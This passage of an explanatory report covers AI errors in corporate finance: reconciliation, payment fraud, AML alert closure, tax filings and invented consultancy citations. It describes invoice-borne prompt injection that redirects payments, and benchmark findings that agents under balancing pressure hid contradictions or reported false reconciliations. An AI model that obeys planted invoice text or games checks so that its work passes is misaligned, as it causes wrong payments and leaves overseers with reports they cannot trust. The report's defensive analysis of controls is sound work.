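Finance staff can check much of their work against records that other organisations keep. Banks issue statements, and a supplier who receives too little will complain. AI errors in finance should therefore be easier to catch than wrongful refusals, provided someone makes the comparison in time. How much time there is depends on what the error leads to:

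| Path to loss | When it usually comes to light | How far the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry carries into the published accounts | Weeks to months later, at a reconciliation or audit; sometimes never | The entry is easy to correct, but dividends and bonuses based on it are hard to recover |
| A payment leaves the company | Days to weeks later, often when the real supplier asks for its money | Usually in full if an honest supplier received it; often not at all if a fraudster did |
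| A forecast or valuation directs an investment | Months to years later, when the company sells the asset or writes it down | Hardly at all, though the company can stop buying more |

### How books can balance with a wrong entry

Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If a company pays $900 for a repair, cash falls by $900 and repair costs rise by $900. When total debits and credits differ, someone has made a mistake. But the totals still match if the bookkeeper records the repair as new equipment, which makes this year's profit too high.

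Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, such as the company's cash account and its bank statement, and explaining any difference. Suppose the bank statement shows $4,200 more going out than the cash account does. An accountant who looks for the missing payment might find that the company paid a supplier twice. An AI agent told to clear the difference could instead post $4,200 to "miscellaneous expenses". The cash account would then match the bank statement, and nobody would ask the supplier for a refund.

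There is some experimental evidence that pressure to balance has this effect. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. In a follow-up with three of the models, software reported any gap between a model's balance sheet and its own entries, and the model could revise once. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

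Some bundles, however, contained contradictory documents, and the right answer for those was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, the rate at which models correctly identified contradictions fell by 13 points for one model and 52 for another. The smaller drop could be due to chance, and all three models are now old. Still, accounting software that rejects an unbalanced close gives an agent much the same feedback.

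Two records can also agree because both lack the same item. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to check costs that a law firm pays for its clients and later recovers. The detailed ledger and the main accounts both showed a balance of zero, so the agent reported that they reconciled. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as client costs. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees. A real firm would understate its profit by $23,500 and might never bill the client.

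### What tests of accounting agents have found

In 2025, the research company Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, which tested whether models could close the books of a real software company month by month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but accuracy fell as errors accumulated. Each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so an uncorrected error stays in the accounts.

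Models have since become good at the routine parts of bookkeeping. ERP News describes a 2026 test in which they exceeded 90% accuracy at classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on complex workflows. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, by the accounting software company Digits, reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions better than outsourced accountants did. But even at 95% accuracy, a business with 5,000 transactions a month would have 250 in the wrong account.

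The most detailed test of the month-end close is the one by Benchek and colleagues. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, and nine models attempted each task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Complete success was much rarer:

| Measure | Best result |
|---|---|
| Grading criteria met, on average | 56.4% |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight attempts | 21.5% |
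| Tasks fully right in all eight attempts | 2.6% |

These figures probably understate how well agents would do an ordinary month's work, because Benchek and colleagues selected companies on whose tasks earlier models had done poorly. The agents also couldn't ask a colleague when something was unclear. The top score on the current leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%. This leaderboard uses 100 tasks instead of 160, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Mercor, which built the test with the finance software company Ramp, still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

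Benchek and colleagues examined failures by the three best models and repeatedly found that a model had the right documents, and often the right intermediate figures, but applied the wrong rule or relied on the wrong authority. In one task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission, an error that a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss.

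### Controls for the monthly close

A script should download bank statements directly from the bank, so that the agent can't supply both sides of the comparison. Statements from suppliers, payroll providers and lenders can also serve as independent records. The agent can propose matches, but a person should approve any entry whose only purpose is to remove a difference. A weekly list of the agent's postings to "miscellaneous" and "suspense" accounts (suspense accounts hold unclassified items) will show whether it is hiding differences there.

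Reconciliation won't find an expense in the wrong category, so someone also needs to trace a sample of transactions in both directions. Checking an entry against its invoice shows whether the entry is right. Searching the books for each contract or invoice can reveal a missing entry, as with the law firm's $23,500.

Ordinary software should do the arithmetic. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an accounting assistant, uses AI to read and interpret documents and fixed calculation programs to compute the figures. It lets staff trace each figure to its source, and it also proposes access rules that stop any one role from both recording and approving a transaction.

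Some figures in the accounts can't be checked against an outside record when they are prepared. For example, a company whose customers owe it $2 million must estimate how much they will never pay. An estimate of 2% reduces profit by $40,000 and one of 5% reduces it by $100,000, but bank statements can't show which is right until much later. Each estimate therefore needs a named human owner who chooses the assumptions, records the evidence for them, and compares last year's estimate with what happened. An AI tool can suggest the 2%, but the owner should be able to justify it without relying on the tool's suggestion.

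A company can run an agent alongside the normal close for a few months before letting its entries into the real accounts. Staff then compare the two sets of entries and check the source wherever they differ, which gives the company an error rate for the agent on its own books. They should also sample entries where the two sets agree, since both can be wrong.

### Why the audit is a late check

External auditors examine the accounts after year-end, test samples, and concentrate on errors large enough to influence readers. By then, a small error may have recurred in 12 monthly closes. Auditors increasingly use AI too, and they know little about how it affects the quality of their work.

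The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's accounting and audit regulator, asked the six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When firms monitored a tool, they mainly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing. The findings describe the firms in mid-2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and other aids rather than to gather audit evidence.

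In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits. Barbour (2026) notes in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the guidance was not a response to known deficiencies in audit quality. That is only mildly reassuring, since a firm that doesn't measure a tool's effect on audit quality is unlikely to notice if the tool has made audits worse.

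In a much more ambitious use of AI, KPMG has since had more than 100 agents audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK companies, in parallel with its ordinary audit team. It did not rely on the AI audit for its formal opinion, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). KPMG's head of UK audit said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the accountants and went deeper. In one area, a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. The FRC holds that "the auditor remains accountable" whatever technology a firm uses.

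Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026) reports that the FRC reviewed the reports of 248 entities in the year to March 2026, and that 14 companies had to restate part of their accounts, four of them in a way that changed profit. Nothing links these errors to AI, but the most common source, the cash flow statement, shows how a mistake can pass a basic check. The usual problem is putting a cash flow in the wrong category, which leaves the closing cash balance unchanged, so a comparison with the bank won't reveal it. The FRC now expects companies to keep effective control over any AI they use in reporting.

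A company can ask its auditor which AI tools it uses, how it tested them and whether they run on the same model as the company's own agent.

### How a wrong payment gets through

An agent with payment rights might handle an invoice like this:

1. It opens an invoice in a shared mailbox and copies the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.
2. It compares the amount with the order and the delivery record.
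3. If the bank account has changed, it updates the supplier's record.
4. It approves the payment, and the bank sends the money.

If the agent misreads $1,860 as $7,860 at step 1 and the order lists $1,860, the comparison at step 2 will catch the error. If there is no order, as with many legal and repair bills, the agent has nothing to compare the figure with and may pay the wrong amount.

Changed bank details enter at step 3. Traditionally, a fraudster pretends to be a supplier and asks the company to change the account number. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quotes a lawyer who says fraudsters now more often hack into the real supplier's systems. The request may then come from an email address the company has dealt with for years, and an agent that checks only the sender will accept it.

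A planted instruction is text in a document that an AI system treats as a command from its user. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for AI agents, describes a normal-looking invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The agent passes the payment system's check because it is authorised to make payments. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* explains that the attack doesn't immediately look suspicious because the attacker uses the agent's access to the payment system and has none of their own.

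PowerDMARC, which sells email security, says researchers found a hidden instruction in real online content that was meant to make an AI assistant pay exactly $5,000. The discovery shows that someone is trying such an attack, but not that any assistant has paid.

### Three-way matching and its blind spot

Accountants' standard protection is three-way matching, which compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived, and the invoice. For example, a company orders 100 chairs at $80, the warehouse records 90, and the supplier bills for 100. The order and the invoice both show $8,000, but the company owes only $7,200 until the other ten chairs arrive. A buyer, a warehouse worker and the supplier usually each produce one of these documents.

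An agent that can edit the documents can make them match when they shouldn't. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a design for running many business agents together, includes among its agents for the month-end close one that resolves discrepancies between goods receipts and invoices. That agent could ask the warehouse to count again, or it could change the delivery record from 90 to 100, so that all three documents match and the company pays for ten chairs it never received. The agent should therefore have read-only access to orders and delivery records.

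Even a perfect match shows only whether the company owes the money and how much, not who will receive it. An invoice that charges the agreed price for chairs the company received will pass all three comparisons even if it lists a fraudster's account number.

### When one agent prepares and approves

Companies normally have one person enter a payment and another approve it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if the approver repeats or overlooks it. If one AI agent does both jobs, a single misreading or planted instruction is enough to send a wrong payment. The log may still show an entry and an approval at separate times, because nobody changed the form when the second person was removed.

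Splitting payment preparation and approval between two agents adds less protection than it seems to if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, because an instruction hidden in the invoice reaches both. A script that never reads the invoice text is a better approver. It can compare the proposed account number with a supplier list that the preparing agent can't edit, and send any mismatch to a person.

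Approval limits also belong in the payment system rather than in a document the agent must interpret. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for business agents, includes a task in which a supervisor asks an agent to register an $86,400 payment and approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file an agent would open sets the limit at $100,000, but a later notice cuts it to $50,000. The right response is to register the payment and refer it to the finance manager. An agent that stops reading after the first file would approve the payment, whereas a payment system with the new limit in its settings would block it.

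### Payment limits, delays and call-backs

A limit on each payment isn't enough. If an agent may pay up to $10,000 without approval, the $5,000 instruction would get through, and could get through again the next day. The company also needs a daily limit on the agent's total payments, and a much lower one on payments to accounts it has never paid. With a limit of $2,000 a day on new accounts, a person would have to approve the $5,000 payment.

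The payment system can hold the first payment to any new or changed account for two working days, which gives staff time to call the supplier. The delay does little harm because most suppliers allow several weeks for payment. Staff should take the phone number from an earlier verified record or the supplier's official website. IRONSCALES's *A PDF Invoice Contained Bank Details for a Money-Mule Account* describes an attacker who put a fake number in the email to intercept that call. If 30 suppliers change accounts in a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take five hours in total.

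An email from a senior manager shouldn't release the payment early. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who posed as chief executives and other senior managers and sent accounts payable departments an "approval" for an invoice of nearly $50,000. Managers should approve payments inside the payment system, under their own login, and the agent should be unable to turn an email into an approval.

*A2AS* also suggests marking invoice text as untrusted and telling the agent to ignore instructions in it. Both are worth doing, but unlike caps, holds and calls, they work only if the model behaves as intended.

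### Zillow's home-buying losses

A valuation can cause large losses even when every payment is correct, as the US property company Zillow found in 2021, before today's language models. Zillow bought homes directly from owners, using its own software to help set the offers, and planned to resell them after light repairs. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought many of them for more than it expected to get back.

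Zillow's chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Prices had risen unusually fast and then slowed, so a forecast made in spring could be badly wrong by autumn. But press reports at the time said managers had deliberately raised offers to catch up with a rival, Opendoor. If so, the software was only part of the problem. Zillow was also short of workers to repair the homes, and the longer repairs were delayed, the more prices could change before the homes were sold. Opendoor kept buying in the same market, which suggests the market alone doesn't explain Zillow's exit, although Opendoor also made heavy losses in 2022.

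A buyer can also overpay when its model is accurate on average. For example, a model might value 1,000 homes worth $300,000 each, with half the valuations $15,000 too high and half $15,000 too low, so the average error is zero. If the company offers those amounts and owners know what their homes are worth, only the 500 with high offers will sell, and the company will overpay by $7.5 million. Testing the model on all 1,000 homes wouldn't show this, so the company has to measure the error on the homes it bought.

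That measurement takes time, and meanwhile the company keeps buying. If it buys 1,000 homes a month and needs four months to resell one, it will own about 4,000 before it has results from the first. If it overpaid by $15,000 on each, it has already lost $60 million. A buyer can limit the loss by capping purchases until enough resales have come in, and by stopping when losses reach a set level. The same applies to a retailer that orders stock from a forecast or a fund that buys bonds on a model's valuation.

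### Language models in financial analysis

Companies now also use language models to collect figures and build the spreadsheets behind investments. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested agents on long tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In January 2026 the best agent completed 24.0% of them on the first attempt. By June the best score was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Scores are changing too quickly for any fixed estimate of the error rate to be reliable, but an agent that fails about half its tasks still needs a person to check its valuations before they go to an investment committee.

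*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about scans of old US Treasury records, each with one exact figure as the answer. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, was right in 64.8% of attempts. Most failed attempts gave a wrong number rather than none, and the most common cause was a misread digit. Many of the scans were poor, so agents should do better with modern digital files.

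The errors were also repeatable. In 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. In 16 of 30 attempts at one question, agents read a faint 8 as a 6 and gave a balance of $6,679,296,407.45, which is $2,000 too low. Asking again, or asking another agent, would often have confirmed the error. An AI judge given the correct answers still passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off.

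The faint digit could be worked out from other figures on the page. Receipts minus withdrawals, the grand total minus one excluded account, and the sum of the 51 state and territory balances all gave $6,679,298,407.45. A company can add the same check to its spreadsheets with a script that recalculates each extracted total from its parts and stops if the results don't match. An error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion wouldn't change any investment, but the same misreading in the first digit would.

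Recalculation can't test an assumption, such as sales growth of 8% a year. Each important assumption should have a human owner, as an estimate in the accounts does. The owner should write down the assumption's source before seeing the valuation it produces, and show the committee what happens if the assumption is wrong. If the investment makes money at 8% growth but loses it at 6%, the committee should spend its time on the evidence for the 8%.

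## Compliance monitoring, regulatory filings and advisory reports

In compliance, AI is often the check itself, whereas in accounting it usually does work that a person or a script has to check. A bank's monitoring tool, for example, looks for customers who launder money. When it misses one, the safeguard has failed without the bank noticing. Unlike an underpaid supplier, a launderer whose transfer went through won't complain, and the bank's records will show a completed review that found nothing suspicious.

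Companies also use AI to write tax returns, regulatory filings and summaries of new rules, and they pay advisers who use it too. Errors in these documents remain there for anyone to find, but readers tend to trust a specialist's work and few open its sources.

### How a bank handles an alert

Banks have to watch for signs of money laundering and report their suspicions to the authorities. Many use software that applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert when an account receives $50,000 and sends nearly all of it abroad within a day. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding fairly quickly whether the activity has an ordinary explanation. If it does, she closes the alert. If not, an investigator takes over and may file a suspicious activity report.

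Sanctions screening compares the names in each payment with lists of people and companies the bank may not deal with. Because many names have several spellings, the software also flags near matches, and an analyst compares details such as the date of birth. The bank holds the payment during this check, so closing a sanctions alert releases the money at once. A money-laundering alert more often concerns a payment that has already gone through. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) explains that most payment companies monitor payments mainly after they go through, to avoid delaying legitimate ones. Closing one of these alerts means the bank files no report and the account stays open.

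AI can raise alerts, rank them, summarise them for the analyst or close them. When it closes an alert, no person sees the case. Ranking can have the same effect if analysts never reach the bottom of the queue.

Analysts make different mistakes, so one may escalate an alert that another would close. A tool that treats a certain pattern as harmless will close every alert that fits it, and a launderer who discovers the pattern can keep using it. The bank may then train the next version of the tool on those closed alerts as examples of innocent behaviour. One compliance officer quoted in Regulation Asia's *What Singapore's AML leaders are learning about AI the hard way* said that firms never get confirmation of most of their suspicions, so they could be training a model on a wrong assumption.

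### Why a random sample misses the missed cases

Suppose a bank gets 100,000 alerts a year, and 1% of them are truly suspicious. An AI tool closes 90% of all alerts, including 5% of the suspicious ones. Analysts now read only 10,000 alerts, and 950 of the 1,000 suspicious cases reach them. The other 50 are among the 90,000 closed alerts.

If the bank reopens 500 closed alerts at random, it will find 0.3 missed cases on average (500 × 50 / 90,000), and it will find none about three times in four. Even if the tool had wrongly closed 200 suspicious alerts instead of 50, the sample would contain none of them about a third of the time.

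If a sample of 500 closed alerts contains no suspicious cases, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all closed alerts are suspicious. But 0.6% of 90,000 closed alerts is 540 cases. The alerts that reached analysts included 950 suspicious cases, so the tool could have missed more than a third of the total and still produced a clean sample.

The bank can take a much larger sample or choose more carefully where to look:

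| Closed alerts reopened | Missed cases found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random from all 90,000 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 5,200 at random from all 90,000 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 500 at random from a risky group of 5,000 | 2.5 | 93% |

The last row assumes that half of the missed cases belong to one group, such as new business accounts that pass money on within a day. A bank can identify such groups from its past cases and from published police and regulatory warnings. At 20 minutes an alert, reviewing the targeted sample takes 167 hours, while reviewing the large random one takes more than 1,700. Targeting won't find a scheme that nobody has thought to look for, so the bank should also keep a small random sample. The random sample would also reveal a sudden fault in the tool.

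### What banks have measured

Published results are encouraging but mostly concern how well AI detects suspicious activity, not how safely it closes alerts. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a global bank that moved from fixed rules to AI risk scores. False positives fell by 60%, and the bank detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. The regulator wants banks to adopt AI and presumably chose cases that had gone well.

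*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. On live alerts, the yield rate (roughly the share of alerts that turn out to be genuine) rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that genuine alerts roughly doubled, from 129 to 269 a month, while false alarms fell from 82 to 33. The figures don't measure how many mules both systems missed.

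Another bank in the HKMA report came closer to measuring misses by applying a new model to customers the old rules had already rated. The model rated one group high-risk that the rules had rated medium-risk. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation and dropped 40% over financial crime concerns. Running a second method over cases the first one passed is a good way to find false negatives, provided the two methods don't miss the same cases.

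Language models look weaker at triage. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested them on synthetic alerts because banks can rarely share real ones. The best version had to cite evidence for its claims and went through what-if tests, which remove a key fact, such as a link to a risky business partner, and check whether the recommendation and the reasons change to match. On escalation, it scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of alerts needing escalation that it caught with the share of its escalations that were right. If the two shares were equal, it would have missed 38% of the alerts that needed escalating.

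None of these results compares an AI tool's closures with analysts' closures of the same alerts, and such a comparison could well favour the tool. Suppose analysts who read all 100,000 alerts wrongly close 15% of the suspicious ones, or 150 cases. If the tool leaves them only 10,000 alerts, they have ten times as long for each and might miss 5% of the 950 suspicious ones that remain, or about 48. With the 50 that the tool wrongly closed, the total is 98 missed cases. A bank can measure its own figures by recording the tool's decisions for a few months while analysts still handle every alert.

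### What regulators say about automatic closure

The clearest statement on automatic closure comes from the June 2026 draft guidelines of the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA. The law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, says the draft allows automatic closure only where automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious or unusual activity or other material risk. AMLA planned to publish the final text in the last quarter of 2026.

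The condition is weaker than it looks, because the automated analysis determines whether an alert seems suspicious. A tool that fails to detect a laundering scheme can close the alert without breaking the rule. Under the draft, companies should also test their monitoring regularly, partly on the results of past escalations and reports. Those records contain only the cases that somebody noticed, so a test based on them alone would miss the same kinds of cases the system misses.

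The Electronic Money Association has asked AMLA to specify how and how often companies should test their data. It also asks what counts as "sufficient information" from a vendor that keeps its algorithms secret, and argues that companies shouldn't need the source code or training data. That seems reasonable for alert closure, because a bank can measure how many known cases a tool misses without seeing how it works.

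US rules are changing. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance. SR 26-2, released at the same time, doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's later framework for examiners does, and it puts closing money-laundering alerts in Tier 2.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed new rules for compliance programmes in the same month. Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* says the proposal is meant to reward banks for useful results, including from effective use of AI. Under the proposal, the compliance officer, their staff and any outside firm that does other anti-money-laundering work for the bank generally wouldn't count as independent testers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.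 A vendor whose tool closes the alerts therefore probably couldn't be its independent tester.

The HKMA holds senior management and boards responsible wherever AI influences a risk assessment, and expects banks to explain how they manage over-reliance on AI.

### Testing closures with known cases

Planting known cases is again the most efficient test. Staff can draw 200 suspicious cases from past reports and published laundering methods, then change the names and amounts so that the tool isn't tested on records it was trained on. If it closes 10 of the 200, its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The bank would learn far less by reopening 500 closed alerts. It should count the misses separately for each type of laundering.

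Cases that come from outside the bank are especially valuable because they were found without the tool. In Hong Kong, for example, a taskforce of police, banks and the regulator shares details of accounts linked to crimes under investigation. Whenever the police or another bank names a customer, the bank should check whether the tool had closed earlier alerts about that customer.

If the tool fails a test, the bank should return the tool's alerts to analysts and reopen those the tool has closed since it last passed. In the example, that means reopening about 7,500 alerts if the bank tests monthly, but could mean 90,000 if it tests yearly.

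### Alerts that AI may not close alone

A person should decide some alerts regardless of what the tool recommends. These might include near matches to a sanctions list that share a birth date or address, and alerts about senior politicians, their relatives and customers the bank has reported before. The bank should select these alerts by facts in the customer's file, not by the tool's risk score. If 4,000 of the 90,000 closed alerts fall into these categories and each takes 15 minutes to review, the rule requires 1,000 hours of work a year.

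Sanctions need extra care because the lists can change overnight. Regulation Asia reports that new sanctions, such as those after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, can outpace models that learn from historical data, so fixed rules and human experts may do better at first. After every list update, the bank can send dummy payments under the new names, with several spellings of each, and confirm that the screening system stops them. Several firms told Regulation Asia that AI was more useful after an alert, for instance in working out who owns a company.

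### Regulatory filings and tax

An error in a filing may go unnoticed for years and recur in every period. Suppose an AI tool wrongly classes a product as exempt from a 20% sales tax. If the company sells $1 million of it a month and the tax authority audits three years later, the company owes $7.2 million plus interest and any penalties. It can't realistically recover the money from its customers.

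Banks also file suspicious activity reports in large numbers. The global bank in the HKMA report filed over 137,000 in 2025. If a bank filing that many let AI draft them all and 1% contained a wrong amount or date, about 1,370 faulty reports a year would reach the authorities.

Public cases of AI errors in tax mostly concern invented legal authorities, an error that is easy to prove. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer appealed against a penalty for failing to notify HMRC of a capital gain. She gave the tax tribunal nine earlier decisions that supported her, all of them invented. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this, but she lost the appeal.

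Tax officials can make the same mistake. In October 2025, the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment of KMG Wires, partly because the officer had relied on three decisions that did not exist. The court said officials must verify AI output before using it. A company that receives an unexpected tax demand should look up the legal sources cited in the demand before paying.

Whoever submits a filing generally remains responsible for its accuracy. US taxpayers, for instance, sign their returns under penalties of perjury even when a paid preparer has filled them in. An adviser who makes an error may owe the company compensation, but the company must still answer to the tax authority first.

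### Tracing each statement to the legal text

Before a company relies on AI for a filing or a compliance policy, someone should check every statement about the law against the statute or regulation itself, in the same way as the citations in a court filing. They should also note the date the wording took effect. A summary on another website isn't enough, because it may be out of date or AI-written. According to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court in April 2026 for a filing that repeatedly misquoted the US bankruptcy code.

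A script can check the rates, thresholds and deadlines in a tax return against a table kept by a tax specialist, and block any return that uses a different value. The script can't determine whether a product belongs in an exempt category, so a specialist should approve each classification the first time the company uses it.

### The Deloitte reports

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on its use of automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 to write. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field, and the book did not exist. He found up to 20 errors, including invented research papers and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Castanet,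 *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*).

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) puts the refund at A$98,000, or 22% of the total. A corrected version of the report disclosed that the writers had used a language model.

The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but Rudge thought the false quotation was serious because the report was in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance. If a recommendation stays the same after its evidence is removed, the client should ask what it was based on.

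In November 2025, a Canadian news outlet reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least four citations to nonexistent sources. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* puts the plan's cost at C$1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) notes that some of the false studies carried real researchers' names.

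### Later cases in consultancies' own research

Most cases reported in 2026 involve reports that consultancies published under their own names. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found several of them. It has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists.

In May, EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty programme fraud. Raconteur says that 16 of its 27 citations were to nonexistent sources. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a paper on AI agents. Only five of the paper's 45 citations led to real sources, according to Infobae, and it gave a figure of 55% where KPMG's own survey had found 71%. In July, GPTZero said it could find no trace of a product that PwC Middle East claimed four governments were using. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research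 full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an accusation that an Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

EY's report was marketing rather than client work, but a business could still base a decision on it. Invented sources also spread. EY had cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist, and ACS's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* traces the citation to an obscure blog post from six months earlier. When GPTZero tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, all three presented false information from the PwC document as true. A second website with the same claim may have copied it, so a checker has to trace the claim to the original study or data.

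### Why clients assumed someone had checked

A client hires an adviser because it lacks the time or expertise to do the work, so it seldom checks the references itself. It also assumes that a large fee pays for careful review. According to Cyrill in *Managing AI Slop*, both Deloitte reports went through quality control, but the reviewers concentrated on whether the argument held together. Cyrill points out that ordinary review looks for calculation errors and inconsistencies, and an invented source causes neither. The Australian department published its report, and a reader who happened to know the field noticed the errors.

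Clients should now assume their advisers use AI unless told otherwise. In a survey that Raconteur cites, 76% of member firms of Britain's Management Consultancies Association said they use it for research and gathering information.

### What to put in the contract

Some buyers have begun to write AI into their contracts. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, publishes model clauses that government buyers can use to make suppliers disclose their use of AI. Disclosure tells the client where to look, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the work. A client can also ask the adviser for:

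- a list of every source, with a link or copy and the passage that supports each claim;
- the name of the person who opened each source, who should not be the person who wrote that part;
- a record of which sections AI helped to draft;
- a set refund for invented sources, and free correction of any conclusion that relied on them.

The client should then open a few of the sources before accepting the report. If a client had checked five random citations in EY's report, the chance of finding at least one nonexistent source would have been more than 99%. In a report with four invented citations out of 200, the chance would be only about 10%. A spot check can expose a report that nobody checked, but only the adviser's full check will reliably find a few invented sources in a long report.

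One named person at the adviser should sign to confirm that the full check is complete, and the client should hold the final payment until it has the signed list. The signatory needs the authority to delay delivery and enough budgeted hours for the check. Checking 200 sources at six minutes each takes 20 hours, a small part of the budget for a million-dollar report.

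## Customer service and sales promises

A company's chatbot answers a customer's question about refunds at once, without anyone at the company seeing the answer first, whereas a client can check a consultant's sources before accepting the report.

If an AI tool writes in an internal note that customers have 60 days to return goods, when the real limit is 30, a colleague who knows the rule may correct it before it causes any loss. If a chatbot tells a customer the same thing, the customer can't tell that it's wrong, because the company sets the rule. The customer may buy something because of the longer return period, and the company may then have to honour it.

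Errors that make a policy sound too strict are harder to find. A customer who is wrongly told that the limit is 14 days will probably give up on day 20 without complaining. Complaints therefore mostly reveal answers that were too generous.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on chatbot promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that it was not available after the trip.

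Moffatt bought two full-fare flights for about C$1,630 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. It then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

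1. The company owed the customer a duty of care, as a business normally does when it sells a service to a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada said the right rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.
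5. The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It came from a small-claims tribunal that decided the case on written evidence, with an employee representing the airline and Moffatt acting without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many. Air Canada never filed the contract terms it relied on. Low wondered in reply whether those terms included an entire agreement clause, which says that only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would hold against a consumer. The tribunal didn't have to decide either question.

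Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. That hardly weakens the tribunal's reasoning, which didn't depend on the technology. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### What courts and regulators have decided since

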